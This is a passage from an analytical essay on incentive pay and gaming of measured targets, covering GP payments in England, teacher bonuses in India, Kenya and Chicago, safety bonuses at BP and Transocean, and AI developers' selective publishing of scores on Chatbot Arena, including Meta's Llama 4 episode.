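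Health checks for people with serious mental illness had less of this protection. The NHS stopped paying for some of these checks and later started again. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when the payments stopped and rose immediately when they resumed. Patients who also had a condition such as diabetes continued to get most of their checks, because doctors were monitoring them closely anyway. Patients whom no other part of the scheme covered were the most exposed to the loss of a payment.

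### Continuity and attention to the patient

Critics of the scheme worry at least as much about things that aren't recorded, such as whether a doctor knows the patient and listens to what the patient came in to say. The evidence is thin. One patient survey that Ho and colleagues describe found that continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) got slightly worse after 2004. But it had only two measurements before the scheme and two after, and most practices also stopped providing care at night and at weekends in 2004, which may have influenced patients' answers.

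Interviews suggest the same. In several studies, practice staff said the targets left them with less attention for patients' own concerns and for work the scheme didn't pay for. These are firsthand impressions, and they can't show how much attention patients lost.

The review also mentions possible evidence that doctors diverted time from other patients to those whose conditions earned payments. Patients with these conditions had more consultations after the scheme began, but the total for all patients did not change. If both findings held in the same practices, other patients must have had fewer consultations. However, the findings come from different studies, so the shift may not have occurred in any one practice.

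There is also evidence of positive spillover. When the NHS paid doctors to record health risks or offer help with smoking for one group of patients, they sometimes did more of the same for groups that earned them nothing. They were doing the same task with different patients, which takes little extra thought. This is no reason to expect that paying for blood tests would make doctors listen better.

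Doctors' choices in Tower Hamlets, a borough in east London, suggest that many found the scheme too narrow. Local health officials let practices leave it without losing money if they joined a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of 36 practices left. Those practices may have wanted better care, less paperwork or both.

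### Whether the losses were small beside the gains

Supporters of the scheme reply that any harm to care it did not reward was small compared with the improvement in care it did. Doran and colleagues also call the harm small. An editorial published with the 2025 review argued that an effective version of the scheme remains essential, according to BMJ Group's *GP performance pay fails to drive lasting changes in quality of care* (2025).

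Weighting the 42 indicators in the table above equally gives a rough test. In the first year, the average paid indicator was 11.8 points above trend and the average unpaid one was 0.3 points below. The supporters are clearly right about that year, even if much of the gain was in recording. By the third year, the average paid indicator was 3.6 points above trend and the average unpaid one was 3.5 points below. The scheme then had a net benefit only if the paid tasks were more numerous or more valuable than the unpaid ones.

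The paid tasks were probably not more numerous than the unpaid ones, since the researchers began with 428 standards of care and the scheme had 76 clinical indicators. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (2012) compared the payments for 28 indicators with estimates of how much each could improve patients' health, and found no relationship. This doesn't show that unpaid tasks were just as valuable, but it weakens the claim that the payments reflected medical priorities.

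The supporters' best argument is that the projected trends were too steep. If improvement would have slowed anyway, the losses were smaller than 3.5 points and the gains larger than 3.6. The admissions data also support their case, since patients with unpaid conditions did not end up in hospital more often than expected. Nobody can calculate the net effect on continuity of care, but on balance the scheme probably did more good than harm to the care that researchers could measure. After three years, the margin was much smaller than the first-year results suggested.

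### The scheme in 2026

England still runs the scheme, in a much reduced form. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 43 indicators worth 582 points, 437 for clinical care and 145 for public health. Two new obesity indicators raised the total by 18 points from 2025/26. Pulse reports in *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* that those 18 points are worth about £25 million. At that rate, the whole scheme would be worth roughly £800 million a year.

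Doctors can still leave patients out of the calculation if the treatment is unsuitable, the patient declines it or the patient doesn't respond to repeated invitations. These exclusions are now called "personalised care adjustments". The guidance forbids blanket exclusions and requires doctors to record a reason for each one.

Even a practice far below the lower threshold can now earn points on three childhood vaccination indicators, provided that it improves by at least five percentage points on its own average over the previous two years. In NHS England's example, a practice that raises the share of toddlers vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella from 50% to 60% earns 5 of the 18 points. Without the change it would earn nothing, because the lower threshold is 86%. Practices that have reached the upper threshold of 96% still earn nothing for improving further.

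Five indicators, worth 140 points (nearly a quarter of the total), depend on whether a patient's last blood pressure reading was at or below a set level. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that practices have gamed this kind of target. In that evidence, readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and were right at the target. A few indicators reward care plans or a shared decision about treatment. None of the 43 indicators measures continuity of care or what patients thought of their care.

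## Rewards for test scores in India, Kenya and Chicago

Because British doctors all joined their payment scheme at once, researchers had to estimate how care would have developed without it. Two trials of teacher rewards, in India and Kenya, avoided this problem by using a lottery to decide which schools could earn rewards for their pupils' test scores. Researchers also tested pupils on material that didn't count towards the rewards. In India, pupils improved in the unrewarded subjects as well. In Kenya, pupils showed little sign of improvement beyond the rewarded exam. In Chicago, schools faced sanctions if too few pupils passed, and the weakest pupils gained nothing.

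### India's bonus for maths and language

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes a trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 schools had the same tests, feedback reports and unannounced visits as the others, but no bonus.

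The bonus depended on the average gain in maths and Telugu, the local language. In the first year, a gain of more than five percentage points earned

bonus = 500 rupees × (gain in percentage points − 5)

A teacher whose pupils gained 12 points therefore received 3,500 rupees (about $78), or 44% of an average month's salary. The programme dropped the five-point threshold in the second year. The bonus had no upper limit, so teachers always had a reason to aim for larger gains. A pupil who took the first test but missed the last one counted as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils away. Outside teams ran the tests, and two cases of cheating were found in the second year.

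The table shows how far pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools after two years. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

| Subject | Did it count towards the bonus? | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
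| Social studies | No | 0.18 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |

Pupils gained as much in social studies as in language, though their teachers received no reward for social studies scores. Science and social studies start in the third grade, so the results for those subjects cover only the older children.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested whether teachers had raised the maths and language scores by drilling pupils on old exams. About 30% of the questions tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form, and pupils in the bonus schools improved about as much on these as on textbook exercises. In the second year, pupils in the bonus schools scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the comparison pupils on new questions and 4.3 points higher on questions from earlier tests. Gains were generally no larger on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, except in language in the second year.

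### Why the unpaid subjects improved

Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the gains in science and social studies to positive spillover. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, even if the teacher does nothing new in science lessons. In the multitask model, such tasks are complementary.

To test the idea, the researchers predicted each pupil's maths and language scores and measured how far the actual scores differed. Pupils who did unexpectedly well also did better in science and social studies, and language generally mattered more than maths. After allowing for this, the researchers found that being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to scores in the subjects that earned no bonus. They concluded that teachers had not changed how they taught those subjects.

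Teachers working harder all day could also explain these figures. One teacher usually taught a class every subject, so the extra effort would have raised all four scores together. An improvement in science attributed to progress in maths and language could then have come from better science lessons. Either way, the bonus did not harm the unrewarded subjects overall. The only faint hint that teachers diverted effort from science is a weakly significant result from the second year, when pupils in the bonus schools did about 0.05 standard deviations worse in science than their progress in maths and language would suggest.

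Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) raise a different doubt in *Teacher Incentives*. Some of the Indian questions were multiple-choice, so pupils may have learned exam technique in maths and language and then used it in other subjects. The gains on open questions make it unlikely that exam technique fully explains the maths and language results, but it is harder to rule out for science and social studies.

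Social Programs That Work, an American review of evidence on social policy, reports that the gains persisted, with an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations in maths after three school years. In a longer follow-up, pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout the five years of primary school were 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 ahead in social studies. The whole-school bonus had smaller effects, which were no longer statistically significant by the end of primary school.

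This is the strongest evidence from any case so far that rewarding a few indicators need not narrow the wider goal, but it covers only school subjects. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores also feared that curiosity and creative thinking would suffer, and the trial did not test either.

### Kenya's prizes for exam results

Glewwe and colleagues studied 100 schools in western Kenya that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers in 50 of these schools, chosen at random. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth $51, which was 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. The prizes went to all teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the best or most improved average results in the government's district exams. Twenty-four schools won something in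 each round.

The charity wanted to stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. Pupils who missed the exam received 15 points out of 100 in six subjects and zero in English, averaging about 13. Those who took it in the second year scored 38 on average. If a school persuaded one more pupil to take the exam and that pupil scored 38, its total therefore rose by 25 points, as much as if 25 pupils had each improved by a point. Before the prizes began, about a fifth of pupils did not take the exam, which cost families 120 shillings ($2).

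By the second year, exam participation was seven percentage points higher in the prize schools than in the others. The prize schools' scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher, and about two-thirds of that gain came from participation. The dropout rate hardly changed, so the extra exam-takers were children who would have been at school anyway. Pupils learn little just from sitting an exam, so most of the gain was gaming, although the teachers broke no rules and did what the formula rewarded.

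The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own exam, which did not count toward the prizes. After adjusting for earlier scores, Glewwe and colleagues found that pupils in the prize schools did 0.14 standard deviations better on the government exam in the second year, but 0.02 worse on the charity's exam.

Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Based on the published margins of error, the effect on the government exam could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.28, which overlaps with the range of −0.14 to 0.11 for the charity's exam.

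The two exams also differed in format. The government's was multiple-choice, while the charity's second-year exam mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. In the first year, when both were multiple-choice, the estimated gains were almost identical at about 0.05, though neither was statistically significant. So teachers may have been training pupils to answer multiple-choice questions. In support of this, pupils in the prize schools improved more on the few hard multiple-choice questions in the charity's English exam than on its blanks. Teachers in exam preparation sessions also told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered.

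Teachers held more of these sessions after the prizes began, according to their headmasters. They didn't come to school more often, and observers saw no change in how they taught. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no increase. This is a reason to be careful with similar claims from India, where 42% of teachers in the bonus schools and 20% in the others said they had set extra homework. In India, too, the bonus had no effect on teachers' attendance.

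In Kenya, no unrewarded outcome clearly fell, so the results don't show narrowing in the strict sense. They support the milder worry that paying for a measure may improve that measure and little else. Exam participation also showed no sign of motivation crowding, since it returned to about the same level as in the comparison schools after the prizes ended.

### Chicago's pass mark

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines a 1996 reform by Chicago's school district and No Child Left Behind, a federal law that took effect in the city's public schools in 2002. Both pressed schools to get more pupils over a pass mark. Schools that did well avoided sanctions but earned no bonus. All schools had to take part, unlike a developer, which can decide not to compete for a prize.

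After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. In an earlier version of the paper, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) found only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest pupils.

A pass mark encourages this pattern because it gives teachers credit for an improvement only if it lifts a pupil to the mark. Suppose a teacher has ten hours for individual help, and each hour raises one pupil's score by one point. Three pupils have scores of 20, 45 and 80, and the pass mark is 50. Five hours with the second pupil add one pass, while ten hours with either of the others add none. If the pass mark drops to 30, only helping the pupil on 20 adds a pass. Under the Indian formula, the ten hours would add ten points to the class total whichever pupil received them.

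Payment thresholds for grassland had a similar effect on farmers close to qualifying. But a farm far below the threshold loses nothing when another farm improves, whereas pupils in a class compete for the same teacher's time.

Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils before and after each reform, without random assignment, so other changes in the schools could have affected the results. But the pattern appeared after two reforms six years apart. The strictness of the pass mark also varied between grades and years, and their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention accordingly. A general change in Chicago's schools would not easily explain that shift.

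They found that the weakest pupils did not gain, which does not mean that those pupils lost ground. *Which Students are Left Behind*, a study of third- and fourth-grade maths scores under No Child Left Behind, comes closer to showing a loss. The law set a required pass rate for each of five racial groups, so a school had most to gain from helping groups just below that rate. At schools likely to face sanctions, pupils in groups that were already succeeding made less progress over the following year than comparable pupils at passing schools. This is consistent with schools moving teachers or money to other groups, though schools at risk of sanctions may also have differed in other ways.

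Some Chicago schools also gamed the tests, according to research cited by Glewwe and colleagues. Jacob found that some schools raised their scores by placing more pupils in special education. Jacob and Levitt estimated that 4% to 5% of the city's elementary school teachers helped pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes testing began.

### Why the results differed

The formula probably explains much of the contrast between India and Chicago. The Indian bonus counted progress at every level, and pupils gained at least 0.1 standard deviations wherever they had started. A payer can use ordinary test scores without encouraging neglect of the weakest pupils by rewarding the average gain instead of the number of passes.

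The contrast between India and Kenya is harder to explain, and teachers' spare capacity can't be the whole reason. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that a bonus is less risky where teachers have been doing little, because they can work harder on the subjects that earn it without taking time from the others. About a quarter of teachers in Indian primary schools were absent on any given day, but a fifth were absent in the Kenyan schools too.

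Kenya's use of whole-school rewards also doesn't fully explain why its results differed from India's. In India, the whole-school bonus still had a clear effect, raising maths and language scores by 0.15 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses.

The two schemes differed more in how easily teachers could raise the indicator without teaching better. In Kenya, teachers could persuade more pupils to take the exam and coach them in multiple-choice technique. In India, teachers who got an absent pupil to take the final test were rewarded only for the progress that pupil had made, and most questions were open-ended. Teachers there also held practice tests and extra classes, but preparing pupils for this broader test probably meant teaching them more of the subject.

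The overlap between paid and unpaid work also varied. Reading helps pupils with science and social studies, but knowing to answer every multiple-choice question doesn't help them when they have to write the answer. In Chicago, helping one pupil may not have helped another. Spillover is therefore most likely when a reward improves a skill that other work requires.

These explanations are plausible, but the three studies can't show how much each one matters. *Pay by Design*, a study of performance pay, notes that few researchers have directly compared designs. Glewwe and colleagues add that teacher training may differ between India and Kenya.

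### What a second test can detect

Scores on a rewarded test can rise because pupils have learned more or because teachers have coached them for that test. A second test without a reward helps to separate the two, because teachers have no financial reason to prepare pupils for it. Glewwe and colleagues report Koretz's finding that a teacher reward programme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had a much smaller effect on another test.

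A second test of the same skill, like the charity's exam in Kenya, can expose gaming but can't show whether teachers neglected other subjects. Researchers need tests of those subjects to find that out, like the Indian tests in science and social studies. Similarly, a payer that offered a prize for factual accuracy in AI models would need a second accuracy test to detect gaming, and separate tests of misuse or security to detect narrowing.

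Both kinds of test still need a comparison group and should come as a surprise where possible. In the first year, Indian schools learned of the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand, so teachers had little time to prepare. By the second year, teachers expected these tests but also knew the results would not affect their bonuses.

Finally, the second test needs enough pupils and schools to detect a difference large enough to matter, and the Kenyan trial may have had too few.

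Even a good second test measures only what pupils can do at the time. Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk (2023) studied the long-run outcomes of pupils in a South Carolina performance-pay programme. The Fordham Institute, an American education policy group, notes in its summary that short-term test results don't always match what happens to pupils later. It says the programme raised achievement where other performance-pay schemes had fallen short. But teachers in the programme received coaching as well as bonuses, so the bonuses alone may not explain the gains.

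## Safety bonuses at BP and Transocean

BP and Transocean, an offshore drilling company, both paid bonuses for keeping injuries rare, and each was reporting record safety figures around the time of a catastrophic explosion. They are the closest precedents for paying AI developers for measured safety, because they measured frequent, mostly small harms and left out rare, enormous ones. Researchers in the school trials could give pupils a second test to see what the rewarded one had missed, but managers of a refinery or a drilling rig have no such test for the risk of an explosion.

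### Frequent injuries and rare explosions

Engineers distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents to individual workers, such as falls, cuts and vehicle crashes, with measures like handrails and seat belts. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous chemicals from industrial equipment, which depends on working valves, alarms and pipes.

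A large site has enough minor injuries to show whether personal safety is improving. If one worker in 100 is hurt each year, a site with 2,600 workers has about 26 injuries a year, and its managers will notice if the number halves. But suppose the same site has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year. The chance of ten years without one is

0.98¹⁰ = 82%

If neglected maintenance raises a site's annual risk of an explosion from 2% to 4%, the site still has a 66% chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence of which risk the site faces.

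A refinery can get more data by counting smaller failures, such as leaks, faulty alarms and overdue inspections, which have more to do with explosions than sprained ankles do. Oil & Gas Journal's *Asset-performance management helps US refiners comply with Baker Report* claims that emphasizing process safety also improves personal safety, but that the reverse is not necessarily true. If so, a company that pays only for fewer injuries is rewarding the kind of safety that is less likely to improve the other.

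### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

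The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost control at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. BP counted a death as one injury. Senior managers had separate performance contracts that also covered deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but these contained no measure of process safety either.

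Three people died at the refinery in 2004, but it was doing very well by the measure in the bonus plan. In July 2004 its managers told a senior BP executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever too. He also praised safety efforts that had prompted an executive to raise their bonus scores.

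Process safety got worse over the same period. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery's completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since 2003, when completing these tasks stopped counting towards bonuses.

The decline at BP resembles what happened in British general practice, where recorded care fell after the payments ended. But BP had no comparison group, and other things changed besides pay. In October 2002 a BP executive declared that refining was in financial "crisis mode", and managers then cut spending on training and other items. Some of the decline would probably have happened whatever the bonus plan rewarded.

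### What the investigators said about cause

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put most of the organisational blame on cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to keep producing. Total maintenance spending at the refinery fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly before BP took it over from Amoco. The board also found that safety goals and rewards focused on injuries and workers' behaviour instead of process safety, and that the low injury rate gave BP a misleading picture of its safety. It did not estimate how much the bonus plan contributed.

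On the board's recommendation, BP also appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries but was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion. Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal that the panel concluded BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also said, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that some of BP's past pay measures "may have had a negative influence" on process safety. Its example was paying workers to keep maintenance on schedule, which might encourage them to take risks. This criticism concerns paying for speed, so it would apply even if BP had never paid for low injury rates.

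There is better evidence that the injury rate misled the people in charge. A BP vice-president said that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. Here the payer narrowed the goal, since the executives treated the injury rate as a measure of all safety. The government's workplace safety agency similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so gave less attention to the risk of rare disasters.

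A survey of the refinery's staff also found signs of diverted attention. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 before the explosion, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not enough about a catastrophe. The consultants reported that managers watched individual injuries more closely because those counted for or against them while they were in the job, whereas the consequences of skimping on equipment might come later, when someone else was in charge.

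It is less clear that preventing injuries took money or staff away from process safety. BP greatly expanded a programme in which staff watched colleagues at work and reported unsafe behaviour. Staff filed 48,000 observations in 2004, and some of the time this took could have gone into checking equipment. But pressure to cut costs did much more to limit maintenance spending, and the bonus plan gave cost control five times as much weight as safety.

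### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010, an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Oil flowed from the well for months. The following year, Transocean told shareholders that it had achieved an "exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010 and that the year had been its best ever for safety.

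The claim rested on two measures, which Transocean (2011) explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. One was the recordable incident rate, the number of work-related injuries, illnesses and deaths per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one incident, as did any injury that needed more than minor first aid. The rate was 0.74, worse than the target of 0.73 but better than the previous year's.

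The other measure was meant to capture how serious an incident could have been. Each incident received a value from 1, if it could have led only to minor first aid, to 30, if it could have killed someone. The company added up the values and calculated

severity rate = total severity value × 200,000 / hours worked

The result was 35.4, better than the target of 38. This measure is an improvement on counting injuries, because a heavy tool that falls and hits nobody still scores. But the scale had no higher value for an accident that could kill a whole crew or pollute a coast. In a company whose staff work 36 million hours a year, one incident with a value of 30 adds only

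30 × 200,000 / 36,000,000 = 0.17

to the rate. Even if the company scored each of 11 deaths separately, they would add just 1.8. Good results on other rigs could easily outweigh that. SkyTruth's *Transocean* (2011), an attack on the bonuses by an environmental group, accepted that the claim might be statistically correct for a company with more than 130 rigs.

Safety made up 25% of the executives' target bonus, split equally between the incident rate and the severity rate. Under the formula, the executives would have received 115% of the target amount for safety. The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the incident rate because of the deaths, and the board's pay committee agreed but still paid for the severity rate. This reduced the safety payment to 67.4% of target.

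The total bonus came to 44.8% of target. Safety contributed almost 17 percentage points, more than a third of the bonus. The rest came from introducing a new computer system, as the executives earned nothing for cash flow or the cost of new rigs. Without the committee's intervention, the bonus would have been about 57% of target.

Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) called the safety claim ludicrous, and Transocean apologised for its "insensitive" wording. SEC staff pressed the company to publish several years of safety data and to show how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with its other rigs' rates. Transocean then restated its account of executive pay in an amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*. It kept safety at 25% of the target bonus for 2011.

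Transocean's pay scheme didn't properly reflect the disaster, but that doesn't mean the scheme helped cause the disaster. Evidence that it did would have to show that the bonus changed decisions made by people on the rig or their managers.

### Why two disasters can't settle the question

Investigators studied BP's bonus plan because the refinery exploded. To tell whether such plans make explosions more likely, they would also need to study refineries that didn't explode. BP's plan was fairly ordinary, since companies have historically left indicators of major accident risk out of their incentive schemes (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014, *Do incentives work?*).

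Suppose 90 out of 100 refineries pay bonuses for low injury rates but not for process safety, while the other ten pay for both. Even if bonuses have no effect on explosions, we should expect about nine in ten of the refineries that explode to pay only for low injury rates. We can therefore learn almost nothing from finding such a plan at BP unless we know how common these plans were elsewhere.

Hindsight is also a problem. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. A search on that scale might turn up neglected warnings at many refineries that never had a disaster. The rising number of leaks at Texas City is better evidence than a single alarming email, because the refinery recorded the leaks year by year before anyone knew what would happen.

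The two cases show that a company can have an excellent injury rate while its equipment deteriorates, and that its leaders can be reassured by the wrong number. We can't tell from two cases how often either happens, or whether BP would have been safer with no safety bonus.

For their book *Risky Rewards*, Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen, two sociologists at the Australian National University, studied bonus arrangements in hazardous industries, including at companies that had not suffered disasters. The study covered 11 large organisations, according to Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's summary. Hopkins and Maslen asked how far people respond to such bonuses and whether companies had followed the advice, given after BP's accidents, to include major accident risk in them. Interviews are a good way to learn how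 managers understand their incentives, but they can't show whether changing those incentives would lead to fewer explosions, and 11 organisations would be far too few to detect such an effect in accident records.

### Injuries and near misses that nobody reports

A worker who reports a cut hand may cost the whole team its bonus. This gives workers a reason to keep quiet and managers a reason not to ask, so the injury rate can fall without anyone being safer. Such gaming also deprives the company of information it could use to prevent the next accident.

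SHP (2022), a British health and safety magazine, describes research that raised this concern. It says safety bonuses may seem to work because companies meet their annual targets, but pressure not to report incidents could be creating an illusion of success. Some interviewees at energy companies still supported the bonuses because they signalled that safety mattered alongside profit and production, which could be true even if the bonuses also discourage reporting.

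Texas City's business plan for 2005 warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The stack that released the liquid had been involved in eight incidents before the explosion. Three were missing from every BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the underreporting mainly to a culture of blame and to managers who didn't act on reports. Nobody has shown how much the bonus contributed.

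Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so they provide a partial check on reported incident rates. In 2009 Transocean recorded its lowest incident rate up to then, 0.77, yet four of its employees died in accidents. Workers might have been leaving more minor injuries unreported, but four deaths are too few to rule out chance.

Companies can also reward people for safety without paying them for a low count of reported incidents. Houette and colleagues drew on 41 interviews and on observation at eight sites in three countries. Managers and supervisors assumed that material rewards were especially motivating, but many employees preferred recognition, training and investment in their wellbeing. Many also preferred group recognition to individual rewards. These are stated preferences, and it is not yet known whether such rewards make people report more.

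### Paying for process safety

The most obvious remedy is to pay for process safety as well. In 2003, two years before the Texas City explosion, British regulators who had investigated accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland told the company that it needed indicators specifically for process safety. Some of these indicators count failures, such as leaks. Others, called leading indicators, measure whether people do the work that prevents failures, such as testing alarms on time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012) argues that leading indicators can do more to prevent accidents, because they reveal weaknesses before something goes wrong.

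Staff at Texas City completed fewer safety tasks after the tasks stopped earning a bonus, which suggests that they respond to such payments. But they also had a habit of ticking boxes. They certified an outdated start-up procedure as current, and ticked off the safety review for the trailers without a proper analysis. If BP had paid generously for completed tasks, staff might have ticked more boxes without doing the work properly. If the bonus is for fewer leaks, staff can instead stop reporting small ones.

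It's hard to say whether better indicators have made refineries safer. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five that the Baker Panel examined, later had a fatal fire, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses alongside Texas City. Neither one more accident nor a few years without one would be enough to show whether the reforms worked.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Two months later, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus score for staff in its commercial aircraft division. This deals with one of the problems at Texas City, where safety had a weight of only 10%, compared with 50% for cost. But American regulators also limited 737 MAX production and stepped up inspections in early 2024, so it would be difficult to credit the bonus with any improvement since then.

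### Deductions and deferred pay

Before the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, Transocean had already tried taking executives' bonuses away after deaths. In 2008 its pay committee cancelled the safety part of the executives' bonus, and in 2009 it cancelled the whole bonus after fatal accidents in four regions. According to Fortune, the committee said the 2009 decision would give executives a stronger incentive to prevent further deaths.

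This doesn't prove that the deductions had no effect, since there might have been more deaths without them. But the committee was inconsistent. Executives lost their entire bonus after four deaths in 2009, then kept 44.8% of their target bonus after the far larger disaster of 2010. A deduction is a weak deterrent if executives can't predict when the board will impose it.

The Texas City consultants identified the problem that savings made today may cause an accident under a later manager. Deferring pay for many years addresses this. At the refinery whose annual risk of an explosion doubles from 2% to 4%, a manager who can lose only this year's bonus has a 4% chance of losing it instead of 2%. If the company holds the bonus for ten years and cancels it after any explosion, the doubled risk raises the chance of losing it from 18% to 34%.

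The drawback is that managers would lose money because of their successors' decisions. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's report, so few of them could have had much influence over the plant's risk for ten years. Managers would probably want higher pay to accept this.

Transocean already deferred some pay for three years, but the amount depended on shareholder returns, not directly on safety. The awards for 2008 to 2010 paid nothing. The company's average share price fell 27% between January and October 2010, so the disaster may well have cost executives more through their shares than through the safety bonus.

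Companies can also soften such losses. In November 2010, Transocean gave three executives special share awards worth $600,000 to $800,000 each, citing competition for talent and the need for stable leadership. The largest went to the chief financial officer, who lost about $40,000 to the pay committee's deduction for the deaths on the Deepwater Horizon.

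## How AI developers have responded to leaderboards and safety ratings

AI developers already compete for public scores. A high place on a leaderboard can win a company customers, press coverage and investors, and a bad safety grade can embarrass it. These incentives are only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to payments. No one promises them a fixed sum for a stated result, so they can't work out what another point is worth, and they may lose goodwill if outsiders catch them gaming the scores. But this evidence comes from the organisations a government would be paying, unlike evidence from farms, medical practices or refineries.

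### How publishing only the best score raises it

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The scores measure popularity, not safety, but Rehse and Valet's proposal for an EU prize relies on the site too.

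In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google in early 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta tested another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

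Suppose a developer submits several versions that are equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on who happens to vote. The developer then publishes

published score = highest of (score 1, score 2, …, score N)

The best score among several versions of a model is, on average, higher than the score of any one version, even though no model has improved. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

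If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points from luck alone. The best of two identical copies would beat the average by 6 points, the best of ten by 17 and the best of 27 by 22.

Singh and colleagues claim much larger effects in their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it disappears as new votes come in. Both sides accept that selection raises scores, but they disagree about how much and for how long.

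Arena also objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be luck. That is true, but a developer exploits that luck when it publishes its best score. Arena has a better argument when the versions really do differ. Private testing then helps a developer find the model people like best, which Arena says is what a good benchmark should do. But that version may not be the best by other standards, or even the one people can use.

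### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, one of Meta's Llama 4 models reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled the model "experimental", but many users assumed it was the version Meta had released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests between models.

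Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Maverick model to suit human preferences. The operators then tested the public version. TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

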